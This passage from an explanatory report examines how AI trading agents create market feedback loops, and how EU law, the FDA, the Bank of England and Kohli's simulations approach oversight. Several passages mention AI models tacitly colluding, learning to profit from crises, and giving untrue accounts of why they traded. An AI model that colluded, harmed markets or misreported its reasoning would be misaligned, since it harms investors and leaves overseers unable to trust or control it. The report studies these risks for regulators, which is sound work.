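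A lender's credit model, for example, learns about repayment only from the people it approves. The EU AI Act classes AI that judges individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Under Article 15(4), a developer might have to approve some borrowers at random or adjust the data to account for applicants who were rejected.

But the wording may miss feedback loops in which the model's outputs are accurate. In the bank example from the theory of retraining, the stable model's predictions were exactly right, even though its loan terms had widened the gap between the two groups' repayment rates. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether a correct prediction can be "possibly biased". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) more generally identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness provisions.

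The phrase "continue to learn" is also ambiguous. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives part of the Act's official reasoning, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". This clearly covers a model that changes its own weights during use, but it may not cover one that staff retrain and release every few months. GPT-4o was updated on that kind of schedule, and users' ratings still helped make it sycophantic.

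These rules do not apply yet. High-risk systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A credit model released in 2027 might therefore keep learning for years without having to comply, as long as its design stays the same.

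The new law left Article 15(4) unchanged but made one other change that concerns feedback loops. Developers and users of AI systems that aren't high-risk may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They aren't required to look for such biases.

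Article 15(4), the Act's explicit rule on feedback loops, doesn't cover trading agents, even those that learn from prices they have moved. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading isn't currently a high-risk use, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually. An agent that deals directly with people may still have to disclose that it is an AI.

### Changes agreed in advance

A high-risk system needs a new assessment under the AI Act whenever somebody substantially modifies it. Applied strictly, this rule would make continuous learning impossible, so Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, exempts changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment.

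The strength of the exception depends on the rigor of that assessment. For most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, the developer carries out the assessment without an outside body. It can therefore decide how far its system may change and also judge whether that decision complies with the Act.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices but reviews the plan itself. Since December 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the changes, give a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

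For example, a company might sell software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a sealed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. If a version fails, the company doesn't release it.

A fixed test set works for stroke-detection software because the software can't change whether a scan shows a stroke. The same scans can test the tenth version as fairly as the first, as long as the developer doesn't tune the software to them. A trading agent has no equivalent test set, because the right answer for a trade depends on a price that the trade itself affects.

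Medical software can still affect the data it is later trained on. If doctors look more closely only at patients the software flags, many of the strokes it misses won't enter the records, and the next version won't learn from them. The test set therefore has to come from patients whom doctors examined thoroughly regardless of the software's output.

An agreed limit on a trading agent could also fail even if the agent stays within it. Suppose a plan lets the agent adjust its multiplier as long as the multiplier stays below 900 shares for each 1-cent rise. Every permitted setting is stable in the original example, but a fall in liquidity can raise the gain above 1 even if the setting doesn't change. The plan would need to limit the loop's measured gain as well as the agent's settings, and the firm would have to keep measuring that gain.

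### The case for technology-neutral rules

Trading firms and their associations generally argue that regulators don't need separate rules for AI. They prefer technology-neutral rules, which restrict what software does in the market and ignore how it works. Existing rules do reach learning systems. EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include machine-learning strategies, and ESMA adds that a firm can't escape the definition by having a person approve each order. (The definition does exclude software that only suggests an investment to somebody who then trades by hand, even if thousands of people follow the same suggestion.)

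A block on large orders works just as well whether the order came from old code, a Q-learning program or a language model. Rules aimed at AI might also target the wrong systems. The selling programs in the crashes of 2010 and 2025 followed simple fixed rules, and Schmitt's bound depends on the size of a program's trades, not on its complexity. Separate rules for AI could encourage firms to keep a crude algorithm when a learning one would be safer.

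These are good arguments for keeping the existing controls, especially for errors within a single firm. Rule 15c3-5 already required the kind of automatic limit that would have contained Knight's losses, so Knight's failure shows poor compliance more than a missing rule.

The argument is weaker when several firms' agents act together. Suppose each firm blocks orders above 1,000 shares. A single agent that buys 1,200 shares for each 1-cent rise is stopped at its first follow-up purchase, when the price has risen by only a cent. But the five smaller agents from the same example, each at a different firm and buying 240 shares for each 1-cent rise, drive the price up by about 21 cents before any of them places an order large enough to block.

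Rules about conduct have a different gap. US law defines spoofing as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it is executed, which is hard to apply to a program that learned a profitable pattern by trial and error. Competition law usually requires proof of an agreement between firms. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated speculators earned extra profits without any agreement, so a ban on agreements wouldn't stop real programs that learned to do the same.

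## Proposals for overseeing AI trading agents

Except for market-wide trading pauses, existing rules mostly control one firm at a time, so they do little about agents at different firms that act alike. The Bank of England has been working on this problem since at least 2024. So far it has produced surveys, simulations and warnings, but no new rules for trading agents.

### The Bank of England's position

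The work belongs mainly to the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee, argued that each firm should control its own trading algorithms, and that every algorithm needs internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* notes that Hall was giving a personal view.

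The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looked at the whole market in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025). It worried that firms relying on a few models or data sets would take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. This can happen even if every firm manages its own risks well, because a firm may not consider how its sales affect others. The FPC also warned that models might collude without their managers' knowledge, or learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. But it saw possible benefits too, such as better risk management, which could leave fewer firms exposed to forced sales. Autonomous trading models didn't yet seem to be widely used, so the FPC planned to monitor the risk through surveys, market data and conversations with firms.

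In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, the journalist Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. If the Bank became concerned, it would tend to speak to the firms first and then to regulators.

The Treasury Committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. It called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring them under financial regulators' oversight. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), a letter dated 1 April that MPs published on 16 April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial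 system* (2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable and said the Bank was developing AI scenarios to inform its existing tests, which isn't quite the separate test the committee had asked for. The Treasury had not yet designated any company and was still gathering evidence.

The letter describes a lot of work, but most of it is research, guidance or consultation, and the disagreement is partly about whether that counts as waiting. The letter also says the risks are likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", which supports the committee's case for acting sooner.

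Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum. She said the Bank of England was experimenting with simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Its partners are Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The simulations will compare portfolio managers based on language models with ones that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). Breeden suggested that this work could also explore controls, including ones that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she did not present this as a plan.

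The Bank's warnings had grown stronger by November, when Hall said that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank said in its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them. The FPC still considered agents to be in limited use in systemically important functions, but wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

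| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Survey of firms' use of AI agents | Published in October 2026 |
| Simulated markets with language-model investors | Under way |
| AI scenarios to inform stress tests | Under way in April 2026 |
| Oversight of major AI and cloud providers | Powers exist, but the Treasury had designated nobody by April 2026 |
| Public policy goals built into agents' objectives | Idea to explore |
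| Market-wide kill switch | Idea to explore |

### When automated advisers sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested several possible controls in a simulated market. Each client has an agent that divides their money between cash and shares in 20 large US companies. Share returns combine real data from 1990 to 2022, rearranged in blocks, with the effect of the agents' own trades. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

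Every day, each agent checks its client's risk. Half of the agents have a volatility target, which limits the share of the portfolio they keep invested to

target volatility / measured volatility

when measured volatility is above the target. If the target is 15% and volatility rises to 20%, the agent sells a quarter of its shares. In addition, 30% of agents halve their holdings once the client has lost 15% from the portfolio's peak.

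Both rules protect the individual client. But the agents calculate volatility from the same prices with the same formula, so many of them sell on the same day. Their sales lower prices and raise volatility, which leads other agents to sell. Clients also consult their agents more often after big price moves, which bunches trades even closer together.

Kohli reports that in the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents' trades pushed the market down by at least 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% when they managed 15%. These losses were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month on staggered dates. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the problem.

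Kohli also replayed past crashes with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash, a fall of about 40%, by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower crash of 2008, they slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before prices reached the bottom.

### Varying the rules, not just the models

The table compares the controls. The last column gives the change in clients' annual return, adjusted for risk, in percentage points.

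| Control | Change in tail loss | Effect on clients |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | No clear change | +0.03 |
| More personalised opinions | +6% | +0.41 |
| Heavy random noise in agents' opinions | +12% | −2.26 |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| Different risk rules for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
| Cap on agents' combined trading | −35% | 0.00 |
| The last three controls together | −63% | +0.36 |

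Using more providers didn't help because agents' assessments mostly move money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from the risk rules, which don't depend on the provider. Random noise made agents trade far more and cost clients a lot.

Using several providers still helps when one fails. When Kohli made one provider's model too pessimistic for five days, the market fell by 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents and by 0.19% if it served 10%. But if every provider had the same error, the market fell by about 1.2% regardless of how many providers there were. Similarly, mixing three language models didn't prevent crashes in Wang and Saxena's simulations, because all three sold in response to the same false headline.

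The best remedy depends on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets and related settings reduced tail losses by 65%. Slower trading reduced them by only 19%, because it can't do much about volatility that comes from the news. When every agent instead had the 15% loss rule, slower trading reduced tail losses by 34%. Varying the rule made no clear difference, because clients with different shares of their money in the market already reach a 15% loss at different times.

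Spreading out a sale has only a small direct effect on the largest imbalance between sales and purchases. In Kohli's model, buyers absorb 5% of any imbalance each day, so selling over five days instead of one lowers the peak by only about 10%. The rest of the benefit probably comes from sales that never happen, either because the slower start triggers fewer risk rules or because the market recovers before the agent finishes. Agents that spread their trades over five days did trade much less over the year.

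Kohli's tail measure also favours slow trading, because it covers only five days at a time. If agents take ten days to sell, it misses part of the fall. But in the replayed crashes, which have no five-day window, the combined controls still reduced the largest agent-caused fall by an average of 62%.

The finding that these controls cost clients nothing is less certain than the finding that they reduce tail losses. Under all 14 other sets of assumptions, the combined controls reduced tail losses by at least 59%. Their estimated effect on clients ranged from −1.03 to +2.73 percentage points a year, and no estimate was clearly different from zero. A client whose agent sells slowly during a long crash would lose more than one whose agent sells at once.

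Kohli's agents follow fixed rules and don't learn. Real firms might tune their risk rules on the same market history and gradually return to similar settings, as the funds of August 2007 did with their trading strategies. Regulators might then have to require variety instead of relying on firms to maintain it. The simulation also leaves out other investors, who might trade ahead of the agents' sales or buy during them.

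### Measuring correlation without seeing client trades

A firm can't tell from its own records whether its agents trade like other firms' agents, and firms can't simply share their clients' trades. Kohli's solution needs only a total to estimate how correlated the trades are.

1. Each firm converts every client's net trade for the day into a standard unit with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that large clients don't dominate.
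2. It adds these numbers up.
3. The firms combine their totals with a cryptographic method called secure aggregation, which reveals only the grand total, S.

The more alike clients trade, the more widely S swings. For N clients with an average correlation of ρ,

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ

If 1,000 clients trade independently, the average of S² is 1,000, so a typical total is about 32 in either direction. If each pair of clients' trades has a correlation of 0.5, the average is 500,500 and a typical total is about 707. Dividing N² by the average of S² gives the equivalent number of independent traders, which is 1,000 in the first case and about 2 in the second.

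The method also adds random noise to the total, so that nobody can work out one client's trades. The supervisor knows the variance of the noise and subtracts it. As the number of clients grows, the swings from correlated trading get larger, but the amount of noise needed to hide one client stays the same. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error was 0.2%.

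The correlation is easy to measure this way, but it turned out to be a poor warning sign. Across 240 simulated markets with varied settings, it explained about 1% of the variation in later tail losses, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. A different index explained 56%:

fragility = price impact × market volatility × √(typical size of agents' combined trades) / (1 − loop gain)

If volatility doubles and agents' combined trades quadruple, the index also quadruples. A supervisor should therefore want to know the total value that agents buy or sell each day. Firms can report this total through the same secure method. The loop gain did not improve the forecasts, because it was small in nearly all of these markets.

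Price impact is harder to measure. Kohli's method for the loop gain compares agents' trades with the same day's price changes, so it can wrongly attribute a fall caused by bad news to the agents. Random variation in when agents trade would help separate the effect of their trades from the effect of news. The supervisor would also need every large platform to take part and label agents' orders.

### What logs could add

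Aggregate trading data can show that agents sold at the same time, but not why. To find the reason, investigators would need logs with synchronized timestamps from several firms. The logs would have to record which model version each agent used, what it had read and when it sent each order. If all the agents had read the same false headline, the remedy might be a second news source. If they had all received the same model update, the provider would have to fix it.

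The logs should include the agents' inputs and orders as well as their explanations. Kohli cites a study that found that language-model traders don't reliably give the real reasons for their decisions. Business Quarter adds that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

Totals and ordinary logs would not easily reveal the kind of tacit collusion Dou, Goldstein and Ji found, because speculators who hold back make their combined orders look unusually calm. If the law gave a supervisor access to two firms' programs, the supervisor could repeat the researchers' test on copies of them by forcing one program to place a larger order.

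### Limits on orders and positions

A limit on orders slows the price movement agents can cause, while a limit on positions caps the total movement. In the share-buying example, five agents together bought 1,200 shares in response to every 1-cent rise. If a rule held their combined purchases to 1,000 shares a round, the price would still rise by a cent every round, but after ten follow-up purchases it would be up 11 cents instead of 32. If each agent could hold at most 2,000 shares, their buying could never raise the price by more than 10 cents.

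Only a limit that applies across firms can restrict their combined orders. Kohli's cap does this by holding agents' total trading to 10% of a day's normal volume once it passes 20%. On its own, the cap took effect on 15% of days, which interferes a lot with normal trading. Combined with slower trading and varied risk rules, it took effect on only 0.7% of days.

Position limits can backfire if they force agents to sell, as leverage limits probably forced funds to do in August 2007. A safer limit would block new purchases without requiring sales.

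### How a halt can make a crash worse

Breeden leaves open whether a market-wide kill switch would stop all trading or only trading by AI agents. Stopping only the agents would remove any that were buying, although it sounds more precise.

Imagine a share that people and agents are selling at a rate of 10,000 a minute. For each dollar the price is below $100, buyers take 5,000 a minute, so the price settles at $98. If agents account for 70% of the selling and 40% of the buying, switching them off leaves 3,000 shares for sale and buyers who take 3,000 per dollar, and the price recovers to $99. If the two percentages are the other way round, it leaves 6,000 shares for sale and buyers who take only 1,500 per dollar, and the price falls to $96. In general, the kill switch multiplies the fall by

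(1 − agents' share of selling) / (1 − agents' share of buying)

A regulator would have to know both shares during the crash, probably within minutes, which is a good reason to build the measuring system before the kill switch. Freezing the agents' orders worked very well in Wang and Saxena's simulations, but other traders in those simulations always bought when the price fell, so the freeze was unlikely to leave the market without buyers.

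Halting trading for everyone avoids this imbalance but gives traders a reason to sell early. Suppose a share costs $96 and trading will halt at $95. An agent that has to sell today expects to get $97 if it waits and there is no halt, but only $92 if there is one. If p is the probability of a halt, waiting earns 97 − 5p dollars on average, so the agent should sell now if p is above 20%. Its sale pushes the price closer to $95, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next agent a stronger reason to sell. A learning agent could learn to sell early from losing money in earlier halts.

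Traders may rush to sell when prices near the level that triggers a trading halt, which economists call the magnet effect. In January 2016, Chinese share markets introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% move and closed the markets for the day after a 7% move. The rule closed the markets on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. The two thresholds were close together, so traders who returned after the pause had little time to sell before the closure, though prices might have fallen sharply even without the rule.

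A short pause in trading gives agents less incentive to sell before it starts, because they lose less from being unable to trade for five seconds than from being unable to trade until the next day. If thousands of agents resume at once with the same information, they may all send the orders they were holding back, so the exchange could reopen with an auction or let agents return in stages.

Some markets have no central exchange that could stop trading. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where AI could also speed up trading, according to a contribution published by the ECB (2026) from the same forum as Breeden's speech.

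### Human approval and changing the objective

Requiring a person to approve each order would slow agents down, and Breeden considers it unrealistic to require approval for everything they do. If Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts each placed one order a day, and a reviewer spent a minute on each, the broker would need more than 300 reviewers working eight-hour days. Customers could approve their own agents' orders instead, but each customer would see one sensible-looking sale and not the thousands of others happening at the same time.

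Breeden also suggests including public policy goals in agents' objectives. For example, a firm might penalise its agent in training for moving prices. But each of the five share-buying agents moves the price only slightly, so the penalty would have to depend on what all of them do together. Firms would also have little reason to adopt the penalty voluntarily, since an agent that sells first in a crash usually loses least.

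### The case for waiting

The sceptics argue, reasonably, that a rule written now might suit agents that nobody ends up using, and that a badly designed halt could do more harm than the agents. Business Quarter reports that in the October 2026 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, and Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. The evidence that AI agents could crash a market together comes from simulations.

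This is a better argument against restricting agents than against measuring what they do. Firms and regulators would need time to agree on how to label agents' orders and combine their totals, and they could test the system while little depends on it. Kohli's results also suggest that, if real markets behave similarly, much of the risk may appear while agents still manage only a small part of the market. Tail losses rose by 0.79 percentage points as agents' market share grew from 1% to 5%, and by 0.75 points as it grew from 5% to 15%.
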